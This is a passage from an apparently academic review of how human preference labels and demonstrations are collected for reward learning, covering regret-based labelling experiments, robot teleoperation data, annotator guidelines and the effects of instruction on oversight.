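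Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. Regret is how far a clip falls short of the best decisions the driver could have made. Write *V* for the most reward the van can still collect from a given position. If nothing depends on chance, then

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - [\, R + V(\text{end}) \,]$$

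and people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination, and the only coin lies three moves away in the opposite direction. In one clip the van fetches the coin, and in the other it drives three moves towards the destination. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6, or 44.

| Clip | Partial return | Most it can still collect | Best possible total | Regret |
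|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the coin | −2 | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |

With β equal to 1, someone who compares partial return will prefer the coin clip 73% of the time, while someone who compares regret will prefer the other clip more than 99% of the time. If people compare regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer from their repeated rejection of the coin clip that coins are bad.

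Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's labels better than partial return did, and that assuming regret led to better reward functions. In an example that suggests why, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first car because nothing bad has happened to it yet. Partial return remains popular because it is simpler to compute, whereas an algorithm that uses regret has to work out the best possible driving under every reward function it considers.

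### Showing people the numbers

In all the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants first learned the game and its scoring. The learning algorithm received only the participants' labels. The researchers then measured conformity, or how well the target formula predicted the labels. They also measured the quality of the learned reward function by how often a van that followed it drove nearly as well as possible.

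In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return while they labelled, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Labels still matched partial return 75% of the time in the group that saw it, compared with 49% in the control group. Labels matched regret 76% of the time in the group that saw it and 56% in the control group. The learned reward functions were generally better too.

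The groups labelled different mixtures of clips, which makes the comparison flawed. Pairs in which one clip ended early, for example at the destination, made up 46% of the labels from people shown partial return and 41% from people shown regret, but only 21% of the control group's. These pairs are especially useful to a learner that assumes partial return, so they may account for some of the improvement. Developers also couldn't use this method in practice, because computing partial return or regret requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn.

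### Teaching people a rule

The second experiment combined instruction with coaching. One group learned to calculate partial return, which the researchers called the "score so far". Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips in the same order as regret when they start from the same place. Both groups practised on sample pairs and were told whether they had chosen correctly. They also learned what to ignore, which for the partial-return group included points the van might score later.

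Each of the three groups had ten people, who labelled 50 pairs each, and all the groups labelled the same pairs. The question also differed, with the control group answering "Which path do you prefer?" and the partial-return group answering "which path has the highest score so far?" Someone can answer the second question perfectly by doing arithmetic, without preferring either path.

Conformity rose for both formulas. The significance tests overstate this evidence because they treat the roughly 500 labels in each group as independent observations, although only ten people gave them. The researchers also replaced people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in the worst outcome, hitting a sheep. They replaced nine of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning about regret may therefore have helped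 people understand the game itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because no group's labels fitted both formulas best.

A developer would need the training to carry over to tasks whose reward function nobody knows. To test whether it does, the researchers taught 30 other people in the van game and then had them label clips from a spaceship game, which gave different points for moves, obstacles and treasure. People who had learned partial return applied it in the new game, but those who had learned regret conformed to it no better than the control group did.

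Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. People taught regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a seven-point scale where 1 meant "very easy", compared with 1.2 for those taught partial return. They were also less confident that they could work out the quantity they had learned. But 2.4 is close to "very easy", so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. The control group's labels already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

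### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. The researchers proposed several wordings, ranked them and chose the winners by vote. Three groups of nine people then labelled clips of the van, each with a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

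The question about outcomes moved labels towards partial return, though less than training had. The question about decision-making had no clear effect on how closely labels matched regret.

A final experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that took the van to a random place. Entering a tunnel can be a good decision for a van far from its destination, even if the van comes out further away. Regret doesn't count that bad luck, but another formula, change in expected return, does, because it adds the reward in the clip to the change in the reward expected afterwards. To encourage people to use this formula, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

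The question did not clearly move people towards the intended formula, and their labels fitted regret significantly better than the control group's did (p < 0.01). The question designed for regret slightly reduced the share of labels that matched regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest trying other wordings, but don't explain why the first question had the wrong effect. Perhaps "to start with" made people think about the driver's first decision instead of where the van ended up. Developers can't tell from reading a question how people will answer it, so they should try it first on a task with a known reward function.

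### Better conformity, worse learning

The table shows the share of labels that agree with the target formula and, in the last column, how the learned reward function compared with the control group's. The researchers judged this comparison from charts, without a statistical test.

| Intervention | Target formula | Control | Taught | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
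| Numbers shown | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
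| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In the third row, training made people conform much more closely to partial return, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their labels than from the control group's. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward functions.

The researchers attribute the failure to a weakness of partial return that Knox and colleagues had proved. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises the score of each three-move clip by 6, so the difference between any two such clips stays the same, and so do the labels. But the van now gains a point for every move, so it earns more by driving around forever than by reaching its destination. Labels based on partial return can differ between these two reward functions only if one clip in a pair is shorter than the other.

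Only 72 of the 500 pairs in the training experiment were of this kind. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 more, with labels computed from the formula and the true points, learning with partial return improved. This supports their explanation, but the extra pairs also improved learning from the control group's labels. So the improvement shows why partial return worked badly for both groups, but not why the trained group did worse.

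One possible reason is that the control group's labels were closer to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when labels follow regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than the reward function. In the example with the coin, a move towards the destination gets 0 and a move away gets −2, because the van wastes one move and needs another to get back. A van that always picks the move with the highest number drives correctly, although the numbers aren't the true points.

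Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this may be why partial return worked well with labels from people trained to use regret. It could also have helped the control group, but this is uncertain. The learner in their experiments had to assign one fixed number to each feature of the game, such as a coin, so it could only roughly represent values that depend on the van's location.

The sixth and eighth rows show the opposite pattern, in which the learned reward function improved although labels matched the formula slightly less often. With nine or ten people in each group, this may be chance. Or people may have made fewer mistakes on the pairs that most affected what the algorithm learned, which the overall percentage of matching labels would not show. Either way, a company that checks only whether trained labellers follow the formula could miss a change in what the algorithm learns.

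### What labellers think the machine can do

Calculating regret also requires assuming that the van will drive perfectly after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge a clip by what they believe the machine will actually do next. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland.

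Two labellers with the same reward function can give opposite labels if they disagree about how likely an accident is. Suppose the cliff road takes 5 minutes and the inland road 10, and both labellers consider going over the edge as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. A labeller who thinks this happens once in 1,000 trips expects the cliff road to take the equivalent of about 6 minutes, and prefers it. A labeller who thinks it happens once in 100 trips expects it to take the equivalent of about 15, and prefers the inland road.

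To test whether such beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of simulated driving videos. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before comparing the pairs, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, analysed data from 46 in each group.

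People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash described the car's skills less favourably, so the video probably changed their beliefs about it. But seeing a crash can also make people more cautious in general. Showing a third group a crash by a different car would help separate these explanations.

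Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labellers with mistaken beliefs, on a grid with a cliff. When the machine never made random moves, a labeller who knew this led it to an average score of 7.9, while one who expected half its moves to be random led it to 3.5. When half the moves were random, the labeller with accurate beliefs again did better, but by a smaller margin (−7.4 against −8.5). With 10% random moves, however, a labeller who wrongly expected perfect behaviour did better than one with accurate beliefs.

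The researchers advise developers to show labellers examples of the machine's current behaviour before asking for labels, and to update the examples as it learns. The examples should be a fair sample, because a developer could steer the labels by hiding failures. This advice can conflict with training people to use regret. People who learn to compare the "biggest possible final score" may choose the cliff road for a car that can't stay on it.

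### Does the training change only how people express themselves?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to leave people's reward functions unchanged, and their experimental design almost guaranteed this because they told participants what everything was worth, including the coins. Participants therefore didn't need to rely on their own preferences. The results show that people can apply a rule to points someone else has assigned, but they don't show how learning such a rule affects a person's own preferences.

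People did not fully accept the rules they followed. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far, people trained to use partial return averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Those trained to use regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. The partial-return group's labels therefore partly reflect obedience. This does little harm if the reward function is known, but otherwise a developer could mistake obedience for preference.

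People may also have no settled preference for the training to leave unchanged. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a judgement only when someone asks for it. In one data set, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, so we can't infer from it how common such differences are in general.

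Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking people the same question again later, with different wording and the options in a different order. These checks can reveal unstable answers, but they can't show that training left someone's preferences unchanged. Someone who always counts coins will answer consistently even if they don't care about coins. The researchers similarly acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the checks.

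A better test would use a task where people have their own preferences, such as about how close a robot carrying coffee may come to their laptop. Researchers could randomly assign people to learn partial return, regret or neither, and estimate each person's reward function with a suitable formula. A few weeks later, everyone would choose between finished robots for their own use, without being asked to follow any rule.

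If the training changed only how people expressed themselves, all three groups should choose similar robots, and the estimated reward functions should predict their choices. If the groups chose different robots, the training probably changed what people wanted. This is possible because people who had rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI kept rejecting them after the AI's training ended. If the groups chose similar robots but the estimates predicted their choices badly, the training would have made people's preferences harder to infer.

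### Single answers from language models

Most preference labels for language models compare single answers, where the choice of formula makes little difference to the algorithm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that the same program's output can be interpreted as the reward for an answer or as a measure of how far the answer falls short of the best one. In both cases, the model learns to give the answer with the highest number. The van experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to train people who compare single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks.

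The labels may still depend on what labellers consider. Suppose a user asks an AI for help with a contract but doesn't say which country's law applies. In one response the AI guesses the country, and in the other it asks. A labeller who thinks about immediate outcomes may prefer the guess because it comes with some advice, while one who thinks about good decisions may prefer the question because it leads to better advice later.

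If the algorithm treats each answer as a separate task, it can't infer the later benefit. Labels based on immediate outcomes would then teach the model to guess, while labels based on regret would teach it to ask. This is a reason to have people consider the rest of the conversation, but none of these experiments tested that instruction with a language model. Professional raters also work from written guidelines, so changing one question might affect them less than it affected people watching the van.

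## What large data collections ask of their human teachers

Companies that train robots and language models employ people for weeks or months to demonstrate tasks or compare outputs, and they learn mostly through experience what to ask of these workers. Their reports and guidelines describe what they ask people to do and what tends to accompany good results, but rarely compare the results of different instructions.

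### Lessons from 200,000 hours of robot data

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team at the robot maker AgiBot describes what it learned from about 207,000 hours of recordings covering some 20,000 tasks. Operators steer robots with hand controllers, screens and headsets, and other robots learn by imitating the recordings. Only a few of the paper's findings draw on the full collection, and most of its advice about demonstrations comes from small tests.

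In one test, a block lay outside the robot's view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. The team trained the robot on three kinds of demonstration and ran 30 trials with each.

| What the operator did | Robot chose the right hand | Robot moved the block |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Used the robot's cameras, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
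| Made the robot lean over and look before reaching | 100% | 60% |

With the first two kinds of demonstration, the robot chose a hand no better than at random, because nothing in its camera images explained the operator's choice. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped. The improvement in choosing a hand is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 40% to 60% in moving the block is only six more successes and could be due to chance.

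An operator who already knows where the block is has no reason to look for it, so this instruction is only for the learner's sake. It is safer than the cook's second hand-wash because the robot won't know where the block is, which makes the search useful to copy.

Copying is harmful when the extra movement has no use. The team trained four robots to move blocks, replacing 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of their 100 demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. At 80%, the average path in the demonstrations was 21.5 cm longer than at 0%, and the robot's own path was 19.4 cm longer, so the robot copied about 90% of the added distance. It copied only 45% of the added jerkiness, and it took 29% longer to finish. These detours were not attempts to teach, but the robot would probably copy a detour made for emphasis just as closely.

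The Maniformer team therefore advises collectors to check the length, smoothness and duration of a demonstration as well as whether it succeeded. These checks would also penalise purposeful searching, which the team wants to keep. A reviewer has to know why the operator made a movement, and can't tell that from the path alone.

Operators often make detours because of their equipment. In a simulation, adding a 200-millisecond delay to the controls doubled the time people needed to reach a 2 cm target, from about 13 to 26 seconds. People overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected themselves. Telling them to move smoothly would not remove the delay. In another test, people took 35.7 seconds to move an item from the floor to a table, but 16.7 seconds when they could control the robot's body parts simultaneously.

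The team's logs also show that novices tend to move one body part at a time, while experienced operators overlap their movements. Six operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks. The team recommends training people to overlap movements, but the logs can't show how much of the improvement came from this habit and how much from everything else the operators learned in those weeks. The logs also measure only how fast people worked, not how much a robot learned from them.

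Differences between operators may even come from their robots. All 30 trials failed when the test robot's joint sensors were calibrated differently from those of the robot used for recording. A collector who ranks operators by how well the resulting robots perform could be ranking them by their robots' calibration.

### Mistakes on purpose

Collectors also ask operators to do things that people doing the task for themselves would avoid, such as making a mistake like fumbling a grasp and then recovering from it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failure can leave a robot in a situation where its original plan no longer works. A robot trained only on flawless demonstrations has no example of what to do next.

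Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps, and every slip ruins the attempt. It will finish

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

of its attempts. If it learns to recover from nine slips in ten, the chance of ruin falls to 0.1% per step, and it will finish about 90%.

A recording of a recovery also contains the mistake that came before it. If every fifth demonstration begins with a deliberate fumble, a robot that imitates whole recordings may learn to fumble about one time in five. The collector can cut the fumble and train only on the recovery, or have a second person knock the object away so that the operator never demonstrates an error. The Maniformer team lists deliberate disturbances and human corrections among the ways to make data more informative, but did not test them.

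A learner that infers rewards can be misled in a different way. Suppose someone normally drops a cup once in 100 attempts. With β equal to 1, the noisy-rationality formula implies that the reward for holding on to the cup is ln 99, or about 4.6, higher than the reward for dropping it. If a collector asks the same person to drop it one time in five, the estimated difference falls to ln 4, or about 1.4. Unless someone has labelled the drops as deliberate, the learner infers that the person cares much less about the cup.

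Varying the starting positions carries less risk because nobody has to do the task badly. The controlled trials of feedback to operators suggest that this variation helps. Collectors have to ask operators for it, because putting an object back where it was is quicker.

Collectors want people to handle each situation the same way. If half the operators steer 30 degrees left of a vase and half steer 30 degrees right, a robot trained to minimise its average squared error will learn the mean of the two, which is straight into the vase. The Maniformer team makes the same argument about robots whose miscalibrated sensors record different angles for the same movement. Newer systems can learn both options and pick one, but they replan every few moments. The team suspects that conflicting examples make successive plans disagree, so a robot might start to the left and then switch to the right.

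A rule that everyone must pass on the left solves this problem, but it hides which side people prefer, just as the instruction to use the grass and the pavement equally hides which surface they prefer.

### Recording people as they are

Another approach lets people do the task with their own hands and leaves the adjustments to software. In *Hand2Robot*, Akash, Nag and colleagues (2026) have people film their hands with a phone worn on a headband. Software reconstructs the hand's movements, recognises which of six kinds of grasp the person is using and works out where a two-fingered gripper should close. It then renders the scene as the robot's cameras would have seen it.

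The software also removes some behavior that other collectors try to train their operators to avoid. It discards everything before the hand's final alignment with the object and substitutes a direct approach at a constant speed, so hesitating on the way to the object does no harm. But it also deletes a slow approach meant to show that the object is fragile.

In the study with lay users, three adults aged 28 to 85 each demonstrated putting a wooden cube in a bowl. They gave 20 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse (a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction), 20 with virtual-reality controllers, and 20 with their bare hands. The researchers trained a robot separately on each set and ran 30 trials with it.

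| How people demonstrated | Successful trials, out of 90 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-reality controllers | 11 | 12.2% |
| SpaceMouse | 41 | 45.6% |
| Bare hands | 78 | 86.7% |

All three people got their best results with bare hands. But they all used the SpaceMouse first and their hands last, by which time they had practiced the task most. The methods also produced different images, and the researchers added 80 copies of the hand demonstrations with altered lighting and camera positions. Akash and colleagues therefore present the result as a comparison of whole systems. It suggests that novices should not have to learn to drive a robot before they can teach it. It doesn't show that natural movements are better than deliberately informative ones, because nobody was asked to make deliberately informative movements.

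Videos of natural movements also leave out information, showing where a hand closes but not how hard it squeezes. In a second study, three people aged 55 to 87 demonstrated moving a tomato while an armband recorded the activity of their forearm muscles. Adding an estimate of grip force improved the robot's success in all five pairings of a person and a robot. To calibrate the armband, people squeezed a measuring device gently and then hard, so even this approach required a little unnatural behaviour. It is also unclear how the software would handle a deliberate mistake, since every clip used to train it to recognise grasps showed a success.

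The most natural method isn't best for every task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks by guiding a robot's arm by hand, using a joystick, or steering it from a distance with hand gestures. The robot then repeated each recorded movement. The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how long the demonstrations took on average.

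| Task | Guiding the arm | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

Guiding the arm was always fastest, but the joystick gave the best recordings of the simplest task. The researchers also noticed that successful demonstrators seemed to plan the whole task before moving and made fewer unnecessary corrections. People may plan well because they are already good at the task, in which case telling others to plan ahead might achieve little. Everyone in the study received the same practical guidelines, such as keeping the cable in contact with its fixtures, so the effect of those guidelines is also unknown.

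### What people who train language models are told

People who help train a language model give demonstrations when they write example answers and preference labels when they rank answers. According to Lambert, a developer and a data company first agree on instructions, often long documents that set priorities and cover unusual cases. Labellers then usually mark which of two answers they prefer, and by how much. Some early projects used an eight-point scale but trained only on which answer won, discarding how strongly labellers preferred it.

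Developers have differed in how much instruction they give. Anthropic reported that for an early data set it chose to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). OpenAI selected labellers partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, which can shape the labels even without instructions.

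The criteria published in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) are much stricter. They require raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety or moral responsibility at all. An answer that lacks depth scores 0 even if it raises a safety concern. A rater might therefore give a high score to an answer they would never want a model to give. That makes sense if the developer measures safety separately, but the score does not measure the rater's overall preference.

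Even detailed guidelines leave room for judgement, which Buyl and colleagues call discretion. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator may want the answer to be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm, and the best answer depends on which of these matters most. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly describes every label as a small act of interpretation.

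To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues took two public data sets of human labels, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, and had the language model GPT-4o judge each pair of answers against 21 principles, one at a time. The principles disagreed in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principles conflicted or none favoured an answer. One can estimate an annotator's priorities from the conflicts, using the same kind of formula that reward learning uses for preferences. For example, if an annotator sides with helpfulness over caution in 70% of conflicts between them, the weight on helpfulness is higher than the weight on caution by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

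When the principles agreed, annotators still chose against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other set. The researchers call such choices arbitrary, but that may be unfair to the annotators, who had never seen the principles. Some of the disagreement also comes from the judge, GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o interpreted the principles, it is unsurprising that its own overall choices contradicted them less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices contradicted them 9.3% of the time on Anthropic's data.

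Writing more principles would not remove discretion, because it would leave fewer pairs without guidance but create conflicts between principles on more pairs. Narrowing the principles would reduce these conflicts but leave more pairs that no principle covers.

### Rating as a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting ratings is partly survey research, because developers question people and combine their answers, and partly content moderation, because the answers determine what a model may say. They say developers tell raters in advance what "good" means and then filter out or average away disagreement, so the resulting labels are not a free expression of what people want. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including the requirements to show that a question measures what it is meant to measure and to define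 whose opinions the answers represent.

Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that 10% of patients die. Answers also shift markedly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. A rating scale with an even number of points doesn't allow a tie, so a labeller without a preference has to produce one, and the reward model will learn from it. The van game experiments showed that question wording can change labels in ways the designer did not intend.

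How a developer should handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If two annotators want different things from a model, the developer might offer different versions of it. If they want the same thing but understand "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues argue, the developer should rewrite the question. The results also depend on whose answers the developer keeps. In one data set, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. This shows that a routine quality check can change what the model learns, though it doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right.

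The survey researcher Stephanie Eckman (2025) recommends writing instructions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, testing them and documenting everything. This advice is for labelling in general, and it is hard to reconcile with the intricate documents that Lambert describes. A longer document covers more cases, but it helps only labellers who read it and remember the relevant part.

### Why good results don't prove that an instruction works

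Buyl and colleagues studied two data sets, one from Peking University and one from Anthropic. Annotators went against the agreed principles half as often in the Peking University data, which names specific categories of harm, as in Anthropic's, where people mostly followed their intuitions. The more specific guidance could explain the gap, but so could the other differences between the data sets, which contain different requests and answers and were labelled by different people.

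Comparing results before and after a change in the instructions' wording within one project is no better. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, labels arrive weekly for about six weeks. Developers use the early weeks to refine the goals and methods, discard more of the data from those weeks, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By then the labellers have had practice and the developer has clarified what it wants, so if the model improves, nobody can tell how much the new wording contributed.

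A company could find out whether its new instructions produce a better reward model by randomly giving half its labellers the old instructions for one more week, then training a separate reward model on each half's data. It would have to evaluate both models on the same test, using criteria that came from neither set of instructions. If the judges used the new instructions, the model trained with those instructions would have an unfair advantage.

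Outsiders can't make such comparisons, because companies publish too little. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model came with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI-generated preferences used to train the latest models is unknown, and data companies' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure isn't enough to judge whose values deployed systems reflect. Without the instructions, someone who sees that labellers consistently chose cautious answers can't tell whether the labellers preferred caution or were told to reward it.

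## What instructed teaching does to human oversight

An overseer relies largely on the recordings and labels people produced to judge whether a machine has learned what people want. Instructing the demonstrators changes both that evidence and the machine. No published experiment seems to have followed the whole process, from instructed demonstrations through training to a reviewer looking for mistakes. Researchers have tested some steps separately and proved others under idealised conditions, but only argument supports the rest.

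### When the test shares the lesson

Suppose labellers would ordinarily choose the more cautious of two answers 55% of the time, but choose it 85% of the time after reading guidelines that favour caution. A model that learns always to prefer the cautious answer will agree with 85% of the labels in a test set collected under the same guidelines, but with only 55% of the labels from people who never read them. An overseer who sees only the first figure will think the model predicts people's judgements well, when much of the agreement comes from the guidelines.

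Language benchmarks provide evidence for this. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks whose questions people had written after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one word pattern, which also appeared in 59% of the training questions and 62% of the test questions. For questions about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions people wrote, though they could have asked "for how much time". In the two benchmarks where the researchers checked, the pattern was much less common when people saw no examples.

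The researchers then trained models either on only the questions with the pattern or on all the questions. These are average scores out of 100 on the six benchmarks where they tested two sizes of model.

| Training questions | Model | Test questions with the pattern | Test questions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | Smaller | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| With the pattern | Larger | 54.5 | 50.0 |
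| All | Smaller | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All | Larger | 54.8 | 53.4 |

A model looks better than it is when most test questions follow the pattern, although questions without the pattern may also be harder. The gap in performance between the two kinds of question is smaller for the larger model, and both models were tiny by today's standards, so current models may handle unfamiliar wording much better. But even a more capable model would learn to prefer caution if all the training labels followed the guidelines on caution.

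A shared instruction does no harm if it states what the developer wants. If a robot is supposed to pass a vase on the left, the test should check that it does. People's instructed answers may also reflect their considered views better than their habits do. The drop from 85% to 55% would show that the guidelines mattered, but not which set of labels was better.

### Who sets the objective

Whoever writes the guidelines decides part of what the machine will learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained the language model InstructGPT in 2022: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". These researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to turn down would-be labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

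Coyne argues that developers often leave it unclear what labellers are for. Labellers may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be giving independent evidence, for instance about whether a community would find an answer offensive. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public. The designers can overrule labellers who only extend their judgement, but not labellers who represent the public.

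For an overseer, a high rate of agreement between labellers and designers is therefore a success if the labellers were supposed to apply the designers' standards, but a warning if they were supposed to represent the public, because the designers may have selected or instructed them until they agreed. Coyne worries that a company could present its labels as the independent judgement of many people while keeping most of the control. Responsibility for a harmful answer would then seem to lie partly with the labellers. Coyne's argument is philosophical and is supported by a reading of published methods, not by an experiment.

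The best reply is that a written instruction is easier to oversee than an unwritten influence, because an overseer can read it, object to it and ask what would happen without it. People also change their behaviour when nobody asks them to. The participants who rejected more unfair offers because an AI was learning from them did so without a written instruction, so an overseer has no document that explains the change.

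But labellers also learn what the designers want from sources other than the document, including answers in a chat room, corrections to individual workers and decisions to stop hiring someone. The blue bar in the coaching trials showed the designers' formula more precisely than most guidelines could. The reply works only if the developer records all of this and shows the record to someone outside the team.

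### Ordinary users after release

A learner trained on deliberate teaching may misread people who aren't teaching. Suppose a household robot puts a mug down next to someone's laptop, and the person says nothing. The robot starts with a 50% chance that the person minds. During training, teachers who minded something corrected it 95% of the time, so the robot lowers that probability to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%.

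Ordinary users are busy and may correct such things only 30% of the time. Their silence should then lower the probability that the spot is off limits only to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. After three independent silences, the robot will be almost certain that it may use the spot, even though the probability that the spot is off limits should still be about 26%.

Research supports parts of this argument. Children who had watched a complete lesson about a toy inferred that there was nothing to find beyond what the teacher had shown them. Milli and Dragan proved that a literal learner is the safer choice when nobody knows whether people are teaching. But nobody seems to have measured how a system trained on teaching demonstrations treats ordinary users after release.

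Telling users how the robot interprets silence would help only the attentive ones. Having the robot ask about the mug once, or learn how often each user corrects it, would be more reliable.

### From errors about people to errors in the reward

The harm from these mismatches depends on how errors in the human model affect the learned reward function. Researchers have studied this mathematically for reward learning in general, but not for deliberate teaching.

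Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result holds for any task with continuous actions, such as steering. However closely the human model must match the person's behaviour, there is some possible person for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half its largest possible value. The researchers construct this person by altering the model's probabilities only around the exact actions in the recordings, and they consider it unlikely that a real model's errors would fall in just those places.

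The encouraging result limits the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here *θ̃* is the set of numbers the learner infers for the reward function, and *θ\** is the true set. *D* is the average difference between the person's action probabilities and the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The constant *c* describes how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the inferred numbers move away from the best ones.

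Suppose a person is indifferent between two paths, but an instruction leads them to take one of them 57% of the time. The noisy-rationality formula predicts 50%, so *D* is about 0.01. If the difference in reward must lie between −1 and 1 and β is 1, *c* is about 0.2. The squared error is then at most about 0.1, so the error is at most about 0.31. With plenty of data, the learner would infer a difference of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28, when the true difference is 0. An instruction that changes behavior only slightly therefore causes only a small error, and halving *D* would halve the limit on the squared error.

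This guarantee requires the data to single out one reward function. It also requires that once any action becomes less likely as some part of the reward increases, it doesn't become more likely again as that part increases further.

Teaching could break this second condition, because how much a teacher emphasizes something often depends on whether the learner might miss it as well as on how much it matters. A hypothetical cook might wash quickly when the risk of contamination is trivial, scrub conspicuously when the risk is real but a novice could overlook it, and wash quickly again when the danger is obvious to everyone. As the risk grows, a quick wash becomes less likely and then more likely.

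Hong and colleagues tested their prediction with several simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed too early. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner human models that ranged from a nearly perfect player to this imitation. The closer the human model was to the imitation, the more accurate the learned reward was. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the players weren't trying to teach it anything.

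Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how people can differ from the model before the learner gets something wrong. They prove that, with unlimited data, a learner using the noisy-rationality formula will find the best way to act if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any worse one and takes every action at least occasionally. The person doesn't have to follow the formula in any other respect.

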